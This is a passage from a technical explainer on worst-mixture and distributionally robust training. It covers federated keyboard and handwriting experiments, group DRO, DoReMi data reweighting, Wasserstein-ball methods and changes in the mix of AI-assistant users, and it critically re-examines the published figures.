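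$$a = \ln\frac{97.0}{86.3} \approx 0.116, \qquad b = \ln\frac{78.5}{62.5} \approx 0.228, \qquad s \approx 66\%.$$

Worst-mixture training raised overall perplexity on the test text from 68.2 to 80.0. These overall figures imply that documents made up about 20% of that text.

Only the third experiment also improved average accuracy. It used Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Mohri and colleagues first trained a simple classifier on all ten, kept the three on which it did worst (shirts, pullovers and T-shirts) and treated each as a group. Worst-mixture training raised accuracy on shirts from 71.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.6% on pullovers and from 86.2% to 84.9% on T-shirts, but the average rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. The average could rise because average-loss training minimizes cross-entropy on the training pictures, and a different model can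 still classify more of the test pictures correctly.

In the clothes experiment, results for shirts varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. If those figures are standard deviations, the average gain of 3.3 points over 50 runs is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The break-even share of shirts is about 28% if the other clothes are all T-shirts and 6% if they are all pullovers, both below the one third that shirts had in training.

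### Questions, answers and handwriting

Ro and colleagues tested AgnosticFedAvg, their version for phones, against two baselines. One was federated averaging on all the data, and the other was federated averaging on the hard group alone. Lower numbers are better for perplexity and higher ones for accuracy:

| Test and group | All data, average loss | Hard group only | Worst-mixture training |
|---|---|---|---|
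| Stack Overflow, answers (perplexity) | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow, questions (perplexity) | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Handwriting, high school students (accuracy) | 82.6% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwriting, census staff (accuracy) | 86.3% | 75.1% | 84.9% |
| Spanish keyboard, Argentina (perplexity) | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish keyboard, other Latin America (perplexity) | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
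| Spanish keyboard, United States (perplexity) | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

On Stack Overflow, the gap between answers and questions shrank from 9.7 to 0.8 points of perplexity, which Ro and colleagues count as a success. But almost nine tenths of the change came from perplexity rising on questions. Questions ended up as the group with the higher perplexity, so the highest perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7. That drop could easily be noise, since the 52.7 had a standard deviation of 0.36 over three trials. The lower of the two groups' next-word accuracies fell from 24.5% (answers) to 23.5% (questions).

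More encouragingly, the worst-mixture model predicted answers better than a model trained only on answers. Ro and colleagues suggest that questions contain features that help predict answers, but that average-loss training doesn't weight these features optimally. They also found that, on both Stack Overflow and the Spanish keyboard, AgnosticFedAvg reached higher accuracy on the hard group within the first 1,000 rounds than federated averaging did. A developer who cares mainly about that group could therefore stop training earlier and reduce communication.

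The method's best result in the 2021 paper came from the handwriting test, which used the EMNIST-62 dataset of letters and digits. High school students wrote about 10% of the training examples, and census staff wrote the rest. Worst-mixture training raised the lower of the two groups' accuracies from 82.6% to 84.9%. Ro and colleagues think accuracy was low for the students because there were fewer of them. But a model trained only on that small amount of student data read their writing with 88.2% accuracy, better than any of the three models did for the census staff. Accuracy was therefore low because average-loss training gave the students' data too little influence, not because their handwriting is especially hard for a network to read. Worst-mixture training works well in this situation because the group's loss can fall a long way.

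### The Spanish keyboard

The largest test ran on real phones. The models trained for 3,000 rounds, with 500 phones in each, on about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million clients. The three groups were phones with Spanish keyboards set to the United States, to Argentina, or to one of several other Latin American countries.

Argentina had the highest perplexity under federated averaging, and AgnosticFedAvg lowered it from 56.0 to 53.4. But perplexity rose from 50.5 to 60.6 in the Latin American group and from 44.2 to 52.2 in the American group. The method is meant to lower the highest of the three perplexities, but on the reported figures the highest was 60.6, compared with 56.0 under ordinary federated averaging.

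Ro and colleagues do not discuss this. They compare the other two groups' losses with those of the model trained on Argentina alone, which were slightly larger, and they call the live experiment a positive result. The accuracy results don't support that description either. The American group had the lowest next-word accuracy, and it fell from 10.5% to 9.6%. Argentina had the highest accuracy of the three (11.9%) before training favoured it, so which group counts as the hard one depends on the measure.

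A model that solved the training problem exactly could not have a higher worst-group training loss than the ordinary model, because the ordinary model was one of the candidates. Either training did not find the exact solution, or test perplexity did not follow training loss. One conjecture is that the group weights changed too slowly. The final model resembles the one trained on Argentina alone, which suggests that Argentina held most of the weight late in training. The weights should have moved back toward the Latin American group once its loss was higher. With the step size from the Stack Overflow test, 0.005, the difference between the final losses would take about 1,100 rounds to double that group's weight relative to Argentina's. Ro and colleagues don't give the step size for the keyboard experiment.

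A difference in sentence length might explain how Argentina gained so much weight, which slow updates alone don't explain. The server divides each group's total loss by its number of examples. If an example is a sentence and its loss is the sum over its words, a group that types longer sentences appears to have a higher loss even when its perplexity is lower. The weight could then stay on Argentina indefinitely. Reporting loss per word, or the group weights over time, would show whether this explanation is right.

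### How large the hard group would have to be

The break-even shares differ widely between the experiments:

| Experiment | Hard group | Share of training data | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Shirts | 33% | 6–28% |
| Handwriting | High school students | 10% of examples | 31% |
| Adult | People with doctorates | 1.3% | 52% |
| Documents and conversation | Documents | 14% of sentences | 66% |
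| Spanish keyboard | Argentina | Not reported | 78–79% |
| Stack Overflow | Answers | 57% of sentences | 89% |

To justify worst-mixture training on any dataset except Fashion MNIST, a developer would need a reason to expect the hard group to grow a lot, about threefold for the students and fortyfold for the doctorate holders. But a developer with such a reason could simply reweight the training data to match the expected mixture.

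These shares are based on the assumption that a unit of loss is equally bad for every user. A developer who gives priority to the worst-off group for moral reasons may accept worse results for the others in the handwriting or Adult experiments. That argument is much weaker for Stack Overflow, where the worst-off group barely gained, and fails for the keyboard. The other groups' worse results are also partly due to training over the whole simplex of mixtures. Limiting the hard group's share would have kept more weight on the other groups, but the two papers report no experiments with narrower sets of mixtures.

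### Hard groups that absorb the weight

Some groups have a high loss that training cannot reduce, as the earlier coin example showed. The film and document experiment contains a milder case. Even a model trained only on documents had a perplexity of 84.0 on them, compared with the ordinary model's 62.5 on conversation. Documents were harder for this network however it was trained, so worst-mixture training kept favouring them until perplexity on conversation had risen nearly as high.

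The specialist models make it possible to measure this. Taking each specialist's loss as the target for its group, the table gives the amount by which the other two models exceed it:

| Model | Excess loss on documents | Excess loss on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| Worst-mixture training | 0.028 | 0.252 |

By this standard, worst-mixture training made the largest shortfall bigger, from 0.144 to 0.252. On the Adult data, by contrast, it roughly halved the largest shortfall. The ordinary model was 4.0 points less accurate than the specialist on doctorate holders and about equal to the specialist on everyone else, while the worst-mixture model was about 2.1 points behind on both. The same method can look wasteful or well balanced depending on how much of the hard group's loss is avoidable. (The specialists are only a rough guide to what is avoidable,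 since mixed training beat the specialist on Stack Overflow answers.)

Bad data makes the problem worse, because the objective doesn't distinguish garbled text from a neglected dialect. Suppose we add a third group of badly scanned pages, full of garbled words, on which no model can get below a loss of 6.9. If the current loss on the scans is 7.0, training will reduce it to 6.9 even if that raises the loss on readable text from 4 to 6.

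### Networks that fit every training example

Worst-mixture training has the opposite difficulty when a network is large enough to memorize its data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using three datasets that contain misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour, only 1,387 of 162,770 faces belong to blond men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" usually appear with a contradiction.

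With standard settings, ordinary training fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. The average and worst-group training losses were both close to zero, so there was almost no loss left to reweight. On new examples from CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' form of worst-mixture training, also got 41.1% on the worst group.

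The remedy was to stop the network from fitting everything. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or ended training early. A network under such limits has to make errors somewhere, and the objective decides where. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and then for group DRO:

| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
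|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | No benefit | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The limits made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups on the two picture datasets, because it then gave up accuracy on them to raise the average. With group DRO, the same limits helped a great deal, and average accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than for ordinary training with the same limits. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ordinary training and 88.9% for group DRO, while average accuracy was 2 points lower for group DRO. If blond men are the worst-off group in both cases, the two methods are equally accurate overall when blond men make up only about 5% of the mixture. The ordinary model did badly on blond men because it had learned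 a shortcut that fails on them, not because they are hard to classify, and a modest loss of accuracy elsewhere was enough to remove the shortcut.

Even with the strong penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_k$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a tuned constant. Like the plus sign in the published version of Mohri and colleagues' penalty, this term shifts weight towards small groups, whose training losses are the least reliable. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

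A simpler method gives every group equal weight from the start. After the wider search, its worst-group accuracy was 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ordinary training. Equal weights don't adapt during training, and on MultiNLI they seem to have overemphasized a rare group. Strong limits may not be the only remedy, since the sampling method of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao did well on CelebA without them.

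This failure mostly doesn't occur in language models trained on each passage about once. Each passage is new to the model when the loss is computed, so memorization can't drive that loss to zero. The next word is also often uncertain even for an ideal predictor. Sagawa and colleagues exempt generative models, in which trade-offs between groups arise naturally. For these models, the more serious danger is that a hard group absorbs the weight. Memorization can return when a developer fine-tunes on a small dataset for several passes, or weights a small source so heavily that its text repeats.

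### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied worst-mixture training to a question that every developer of a language model faces, namely how much text to take from each source for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of the sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by worst-mixture training on its excess loss, which is its own loss minus the reference model's. Average the source weights over the whole run.
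3. Discard the proxy. Draw a new dataset with the averaged weights and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

Subtracting the reference loss is meant to keep unpredictable text from getting too much weight. Suppose the proxy has losses of 4.5 and 3.0 on two sources, and the reference model has losses of 4.4 and 2.6. With equal starting weights and Xie and colleagues' step size of 1, an update on the raw losses would move the weights to 82% and 18%. An update on the excess losses, 0.1 and 0.4, would move them to 43% and 57%. The first source is harder, but there is little evidence that a model of this size could do better on it. Xie and colleagues also tested using the proxy's loss alone, in a comparison of models with 280 million parameters. The resulting model was less accurate on test tasks than one trained with DoReMi's weights.

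The DoReMi experiments used The Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources, with two small models of 280 million parameters and a main model of 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the main one. DoReMi raised general web text from 11% of the mixture to 61% and cut arXiv scientific papers from 11% to 0.4%. On five tasks, mostly question answering, the main model's accuracy was on average 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on The Pile's default mixture. It reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

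Every source's loss fell, including those with less weight than before, whereas the keyboard experiments improved some groups at the expense of others. The highest loss on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46, and the average from 1.64 to 1.40. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that very predictable and very unpredictable text both take few examples to learn, so more of the training can go to sources that also improve results on the rest. The starting mixture also matters, because people had set The Pile's default weights by judgment, and an inefficient mixture leaves room for every source to improve.

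The result is weaker evidence for worst-mixture training, because DoReMi discards the model that this training produces. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources, and its highest loss was 2.11, against 1.94 for the ordinary model. A fresh model trained with the proxy's averaged source weights beat the ordinary model on 19 sources. However, the weights were unstable, as the 1-billion-parameter proxy favoured a different collection of web pages than the smaller proxy did.

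### Later tests of data reweighting

DoReMi's advantage shrinks against a better baseline. On a second dataset, with eight sources, Xie and colleagues compared it with a mixture that gives each source an equal share. The first round of DoReMi only matched this baseline. DoReMi needed a second round, with the first round's weights as the new default, to match weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

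In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources and compared average perplexity. Their main baseline was equal shares, which need no extra training runs. Each existing method, including DoReMi, did worse than equal shares on at least one combination, by as much as 6.9 points of perplexity.

Chen and colleagues argue that these methods misjudge how a change in the mixture will change the losses. DoReMi in effect assumes that training on a source improves the model only on that source. If web text also teaches the model a lot about books, DoReMi can't count that benefit. Aioli, their own method, estimates these cross-effects during training. It did better than equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't directly test DoReMi's objective, since average perplexity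 can improve while the worst source falls behind.

More recent papers mostly criticize the method's instability and the computation it requires. According to *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi depends on the quality of the reference model, and its weights fluctuate considerably during training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes such fluctuations to noisy loss estimates when the model sees each text only once. One-pass training thus avoids vanishing losses but gives the adversary a noisy signal. *DomainPilot* (2026) notes that the loss on a single text mixes together novelty, noise, subject difficulty and the instability of short texts. It also says that DoReMi triples the total computation. That would be right if all three models were the same size, but with Xie and colleagues' small models the extra computation was 8%.

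DoReMi is still a standard baseline, for instance in *CausalMix* (2026), but developers now have other ways to choose a mixture. RegMix, another baseline in that paper, trains many small models on different mixtures and predicts which mixture will work best. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for the same choice and validates it at scale on OLMo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Such methods can aim for a good average without using an adversary.

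Researchers still study reweighting during training. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) describes a new rule for updating group weights and tests it in the continued pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The paper calls this test preliminary and reports average accuracy over tasks, so, like the comparison in *Aioli*, the test can't show whether the worst-off source gained.

The trade-offs of 2019 and 2021 therefore remain largely untested on current language models. They may be milder there, because groups compete only to the extent that the model can't tell them apart or lacks the capacity to serve both. A large model has much more capacity than a small LSTM, and it can usually recognize from a few lines whether it is reading film dialogue or a news report. But when two groups continue the same text differently, a larger model faces the same conflict as a small one.

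## Users outside the mixture set and errors in the client data

In the federated experiments of 2019 and 2021, the test examples came from the same groups as the training examples. Real use can differ from training in ways that no mixture weights describe. New kinds of users arrive, existing groups change their habits, and a small group's training data may have misrepresented it.

### A group that was not in training

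Mohri and colleagues cover new groups with a short extension of Theorem 2, their generalization bound. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of examples at deployment, which no longer has to be a mixture of the training groups. Its $\ell_1$ distance from the nearest mixture in the set is

$$\ell_1(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_\Lambda) = \min_{\lambda\in\Lambda} \sum_{x,y} \big|\mathcal{D}(x,y) - \mathcal{D}_\lambda(x,y)\big| .$$

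The distance is 0 if $\mathcal{D}$ is one of the mixtures and 2 if it has no examples in common with any of them. By Corollary 4 of Mohri and colleagues' preprint, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le B_\Lambda(h) + M\,\ell_1(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_\Lambda),$$

where $B_\Lambda(h)$ is the upper limit that Theorem 2 sets on the model's worst-mixture loss. The only new term is $M$, the largest possible loss on one example, times the distance.

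Suppose 10% of the traffic comes from a group unlike any in training and the other 90% is a mixture in the set. The new group adds 0.1 of probability on examples that the mixture never produces, and the old groups lose 0.1. The $\ell_1$ distance is therefore 0.2, and the bound rises by $0.2M$. The true loss can rise by at most $0.1M$, which happens when the model has no loss on the old groups and the largest possible loss on the new one. In general, half the $\ell_1$ distance is enough for losses between 0 and $M$, because only the added probability can raise the loss.

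The same term applies when existing groups outgrow the limits the developer set. In the earlier example with group losses of 0.5 and 1.5, suppose the developer capped the second group at 30% of users and it reaches 40%. The loss then rises from the worst-mixture value of 0.8 to 0.9. If the two groups have no examples in common, the distance is again 0.2. With cross-entropy loss and a largest loss of 13.8, as before, the corollary allows for a rise of almost 2.8.

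The corollary mainly shows that a few unfamiliar users can't raise the average loss much. The model may still fail completely on those users. A developer can get a better idea of the loss on unfamiliar users by leaving out one known group at a time, training on the rest and testing on the group left out. This works to the extent that future groups differ from the current ones about as much as the current ones differ from each other.

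### Clients that never took part

Even within a known group, most phones never contribute to training. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separated the resulting error from ordinary overfitting. They treat clients as random draws from a population of clients, each with its own distribution of data, and split a dataset in three:

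1. Set aside some of the clients, for example 20%, and use none of their data in training.
2. Set aside some of each remaining client's examples, again perhaps 20%.
3. Train on what is left.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 on the training examples, 1.2 on new examples from participating clients and 1.5 on clients that took no part. The increase from 1.0 to 1.2 is the out-of-sample gap, and the increase from 1.2 to 1.5 is the participation gap. Researchers had usually held out either examples or clients. Holding out only examples would show a gap of 0.2 here, while holding out only clients would show a gap of 0.5 without showing how much of it came from unfamiliar clients.

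Yuan and colleagues found significant participation gaps on all six of their tasks, four with images and two with text. On both text tasks, Shakespeare and Stack Overflow, the gap suggested that the model was overfitting to the clients in training. They also found that a common way of simulating federated data understates the gap. Researchers often take an ordinary dataset and give each artificial client a different mix of labels, such as mostly threes and sevens from a set of handwritten digits. On the EMNIST digits, this produced more varied label mixes than dividing the data by writer, but a much smaller participation gap. The artificial clients all drew their threes from the same pool, so the handwriting didn't differ from client to client as it does between real writers.

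In worst-mixture training, a group's loss on new examples from participating phones can underestimate its loss at deployment, and the wrong group may appear to have the highest loss. If region A has a loss of 1.4 on participating phones and 1.8 on others, while region B has 1.5 on both, training based only on participating phones will give more weight to B, even though A has the higher loss on the other phones. The server should therefore hold out some phones in every group.

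Held-out phones come from the same sampling process as the others, so phones with too little memory to run Google's training code, for instance, would be missing from all three parts of the data. The participation gap measures how much the model's performance drops on other clients that the server could have reached, and it may understate the drop on clients that the server could not reach.

This measurement is still not routine. In 2025, *Generalization in Federated Learning* noted that most theoretical studies focused on the out-of-sample gap. *pMixFed* (2025) tested methods on clients that had never taken part in training and reported poor results for FedAlt and FedSim, two methods that give each client a partly personal model. The results of its own method on such clients improved when more clients took part in training.

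*FL-MedSegBench* (2026) tested methods for outlining organs and lesions in medical images on five datasets from outside the training consortium. One method, FedLWS, did best on new eye and prostate images, and it had also led on most of the participating clients for those tasks. On polyp images it had been among the worst for participating clients, and its Dice score on a new polyp dataset was only 20.69% (100% is a perfect outline and 0% is no overlap). *FL-MedSegBench* concludes that improving results for participating clients may be a more direct way to improve them for new clients than using special techniques for unseen sites. However, the evidence is a pattern across a few tasks, and it compares methods with each other instead of measuring one model's gap between participating and new clients.

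### Measuring small changes

The $\ell_1$ distance can't distinguish a slight change from a complete one. If a hospital recalibrates a scanner and every brightness reading rises by 0.01, the new readings may match none of the old ones exactly. The $\ell_1$ distance is then 2, the same as if the hospital had switched from scans to X-rays.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the examples are. Each distribution can be pictured as a pile of sand, with more sand where examples are more common. The work needed to move a grain is its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other. For the recalibrated scanner, this distance is 0.01. Higher orders penalize long moves more.

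This distance limits how much the average loss can change if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most some constant $L$. The average loss then changes by at most $L$ times the average distance the examples move. If 10% of traffic comes from a new group at a distance of 0.5 from an existing one, and $L$ is 1, the overall loss is at most 0.05 higher than if that traffic came from the existing group. The corollary allows an increase of up to 0.2 when the largest loss is 1. But if the new group is far from all the existing ones, the Wasserstein distance gives no better guarantee than the corollary.

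### A ball around each client's data

Liu and colleagues use this distance to guard against an unknown mixture and against errors in each client's data at the same time, first in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* and then in a longer paper. For each client $k$, let $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_k$ be the distribution of its training examples, with equal probability on each. They surround it with a ball of radius $r_k$, which contains every distribution within that Wasserstein distance. The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of distributions from the balls:

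$$\Big\{ \sum_k \lambda_k Q_k \;:\; \lambda \in \Delta_p,\;\; W(Q_k, \widehat{\mathcal{D}}_k) \le r_k \text{ for every } k \Big\}.$$

Finding the worst case looks like a large joint problem over all the weights and distributions, but it separates by client. The loss on the mixture is $\sum_k \lambda_k \mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[\ell]$, and $Q_k$ appears in only one term of the sum, with a weight that can't be negative. The worst choice of $Q_k$ is therefore the same whatever the other clients' distributions are:

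$$\max_{\lambda,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_p} \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[\ell] \;=\; \max_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k \max_{W(Q_k,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_k)\le r_k} \mathbb{E}_{Q_k}[\ell].$$

Each client can solve its own inner problem without sharing data, and the server then solves an ordinary worst-mixture problem with higher client losses. If the distance has order 1 and the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, client $k$'s loss rises by at most $L r_k$.

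The extra margin can change which client counts as the worst. Suppose a large hospital has a loss of 0.50 and a radius of 0.05, while a small clinic has a loss of 0.40 and a radius of 0.30. With $L = 1$, their losses can rise to 0.55 and 0.70. Training then gives the clinic more weight, although its measured loss is lower, because that loss is less certain. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment had a similar effect by adding more to the training losses of smaller groups. The balls also affect the choice of model directly, because $L$ is smaller for models whose predictions change less when the input changes slightly.

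### How large the balls must be

If every ball contains its client's true distribution, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the true distributions. The robust training loss is then an upper limit on the expected loss at deployment for any of these mixtures. Because the clients' samples are independent, the probability that every ball contains its client's true distribution is at least the product of the separate probabilities. With 20 clients at 95% each, that product is 36%. To reach 95% overall, each ball needs a probability of about 99.7%.

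Liu and colleagues give a second argument for the case where the clients are similar. Suppose the true distributions are all within $\delta$ of each other. If one client's sample is within $r_k - \delta$ of its true distribution, that client's ball also contains all the others' true distributions. Only one client needs to meet this condition, so even if each of the 20 clients has only a 20% chance, the probability that at least one does is about 99%. But if one client can stand in for all the others, not knowing the mixture does little harm anyway.

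The upper limit can also be far above the actual loss. When every ball contains its true distribution, the limit exceeds the loss by at most $L(2r + \delta)$, where $r$ is the largest radius. The $2r$ term arises because the worst distribution in a ball and the true one can lie on opposite sides of the sample. The $\delta$ term arises because the users may belong to an easier client than the worst one. More data allows smaller balls but doesn't reduce $\delta$, so *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* recommends narrowing the set of mixtures when differences between clients dominate this bound.

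When examples have many dimensions, the radius needed for a given probability shrinks very slowly as the number of examples grows. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions and distance of order 1, the radius is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$ if $d$ is above 2. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 divides it by about 1.6 in ten dimensions, and reduces it by less than 1% for images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 dimensions. In one dimension, the rate is $N^{-1/2}$ and the same increase divides the radius by 10. The radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions because points there are far apart. In ten dimensions, a client needs about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many examples to halve the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example.

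A developer does not need to cover the whole distribution, because only the losses of the candidate models matter. The margin in Theorem 2 shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size in any dimension, although it depends on the complexity of the model class. A guarantee based on Wasserstein balls is therefore often much too cautious if sampling error is the only concern.

Drift within a group is a better reason to use the balls, since Theorem 2 doesn't cover it. If a client's distribution moves by a distance $d_k$ after training, a ball with radius $r_k + d_k$ still contains it, by the triangle inequality. Liu and colleagues' probabilities don't account for this drift, so the developer has to estimate $d_k$ separately.

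### Training on harder examples

To make training practical, Liu and colleagues replace the balls with a penalty. For each training example $\zeta$, client $k$ looks for a nearby example $\xi$ that makes

$$\ell(\xi) - \rho_k\, c(\zeta, \xi)$$

as large as possible, where $c$ is the cost of moving from $\zeta$ to $\xi$ and $\rho_k$ sets the price. The client then takes its gradient step on $\xi$. If the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance, the cost is the squared distance and $\rho_k$ is 5, the best move is 0.1 units long. Halving $\rho_k$ doubles it. A lower price thus acts like a larger ball, but the radius depends on the current model, so a developer who sets $\rho_k$ doesn't know beforehand whether the ball will contain the true distribution.

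Apart from these altered examples, BiDRO-FedAvg closely follows DRFA, the algorithm that selects clients by weight and uses a random snapshot to update the weights. For convex losses, it has DRFA's rate of $T^{-3/8}$, plus a term for imprecision in the search for harder examples. The proof uses about $T^{1/8}$ local steps per round, so an error of 0.01 takes about 46,000 rounds, ignoring constants and the extra term. The conference version, BiDRO-FL, has a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, which gives the same error in 10,000 rounds, but it needs every client in every round. On these bounds, the advantage of BiDRO-FedAvg is that it can work with a few clients at a time.

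According to Liu and colleagues, two methods from 2025 also combine the two kinds of protection. Wang and colleagues' DRO-FL is federated and designed to withstand outliers, but it uses a single radius and needs every client in every round. Its unbalanced Wasserstein distance addresses a weakness of the ordinary one. If one of a client's 100 examples is corrupted and lies 100 units from where it should be, the ordinary distance between the corrupted and clean data can be as large as 1. A ball that includes the clean data must then also allow every example to move by one unit. An unbalanced distance allows some of the data's weight to be added or removed, with a penalty, so one bad record has less influence. Konti and colleagues allow a separate radius for each source, as BiDRO-FedAvg does, but their algorithm runs in one place with access to all the data.

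### A simulation of six markets

Liu and colleagues tested BiDRO-FedAvg on synthetic data about the demand for a product. Six clients represent markets at different stages, from emerging to "volatile late". The emerging market supplies 600 of the 1,000 training examples and the volatile one 25. At deployment the shares are reversed, so the volatile market makes up 60% instead of 2.5%. Prices, advertising and market maturity also drift in every market except the emerging one. A linear model predicts demand, and the table gives its mean squared error over ten runs:

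| Method | Protection | All clients, one local step | Equal number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | None | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| Mohri and colleagues' method | Mixture | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | Mixture | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| DRO-FL | Mixture and client data, one penalty | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | Mixture and client data, separate penalties | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

When all clients take part, protection against the mixture accounts for about 94% of the improvement over federated averaging. The balls add 0.0012 to the improvement, about half the standard deviation of either method's error. The ten runs used paired data, so comparing the methods run by run could show whether this difference is reliable, but the separate averages can't.

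The comparison with DRO-FL is also hard to interpret. DRO-FL used a penalty of 8 for all six markets, while BiDRO-FedAvg used penalties from 9.6 for the emerging market down to 5.6 for the volatile one. A lower penalty gives more protection, so BiDRO-FedAvg gave the most protection to the volatile market, which dominated the test. A version with a penalty of 5.6 everywhere would have shown whether separate penalties matter or only a low penalty for the volatile market. Both methods used the ordinary squared distance, so the test did not evaluate Wang and colleagues' protection against outliers.

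When the mixture matched training, federated averaging had the lowest error. BiDRO-FedAvg did best once the volatile market's share reached about 31% with all clients taking part, or 38% with equal rounds. These results are only weak evidence against protecting a model from drift, because the market with 60% of the training weight did not drift. In a separate test with the mixture fully reversed, BiDRO-FedAvg did best at every level of drift, including none, so its advantage may come partly from steadier estimates for markets with few examples.

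The conference version reports a larger advantage for BiDRO-FL in a simpler regression with five clients, where its error was 0.0047 and that of Mohri and colleagues' method was 0.0132. But the test mixture used the weights that BiDRO-FL had reached at the end of training, which favours BiDRO-FL.

### When a wider set is worth its cost

Balls make training more cautious in two ways. They can shift weight towards clients with little data and away from clients whose losses are well measured, and they make the model rely less on any input that might change. If advertising is a strong predictor of demand and stays reliable, a model trained to tolerate errors in it will use it too little. A ball also allows movement in every direction, although real drift often has a known direction, such as rising prices. When the direction is known, the developer can shift the prices in the training data and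 leave the other inputs alone.

The Wasserstein distance between last year's data and this year's can be a poor guide for setting the radius, because in ten dimensions two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, for the same reason that the radii shrink slowly. Testing last year's model on this year's data from each client avoids this problem because it measures the change in loss directly. If the loss rose by 0.02 at nine hospitals and by 0.30 at the tenth, the developer has good reason to look for the cause at the tenth before giving all ten a larger radius.

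The distance measure must also suit the data. A price difference of 0.01 is small, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer even though it changes only one word. For text, a developer would first need a measure under which nearby examples should get similar predictions.

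## Assistants whose user population changes

AI assistants now have a different mix of users than they had at first. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's records to show that about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names in the first few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

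People also change what they use an assistant for. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled, but other messages grew eightfold, so the non-work share rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues attributed this shift mostly to changing habits within each cohort of users, and little to the arrival of new users. This is a reason to group the data by kind of request instead of by kind of user.

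The newest figures come from a sample of a million messages a month, which OpenAI sorts with a language model. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files. The table adds the skewness for a model trained on the July 2024 mixture and used in September 2026, with everything outside the named group as a second group:

| Group | Share of requests, July 2024 | Share of requests, September 2026 | Skewness |
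|---|---|---|---|
| Users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% | 1.04 |
| Users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% | 1.03 |
| Users aged 65 and older | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.04 |
| Work | 51.6% | 32.2% | 1.15 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | 1.07 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | 1.24 |

For media requests, 10,000 old examples are worth about 8,100 from the new mixture. Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% over the same period, and practical advice rose from 26.1% to 28.1%. With requests divided into five groups (writing, practical advice, technical help, media and everything else), the skewness is 1.41, so 10,000 old examples are worth 7,100. Media requests account for more than half of the excess over 1 because they started from a small share. If a group grew from 2% to 20%, the skewness would be $0.2^2/0.02 + 0.8^2/0.98 \approx 2.65$, and 10,000 examples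 would be worth about 3,800, a larger loss than two years of change in ChatGPT's use produced.

Moving a model between products can change its mix of requests more than two years of drift does. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, while Anthropic reported in September 2025 that coding was 36% of its sample of Claude use. The two companies classify requests differently, but taken at face value, these shares give a skewness of 3.5.

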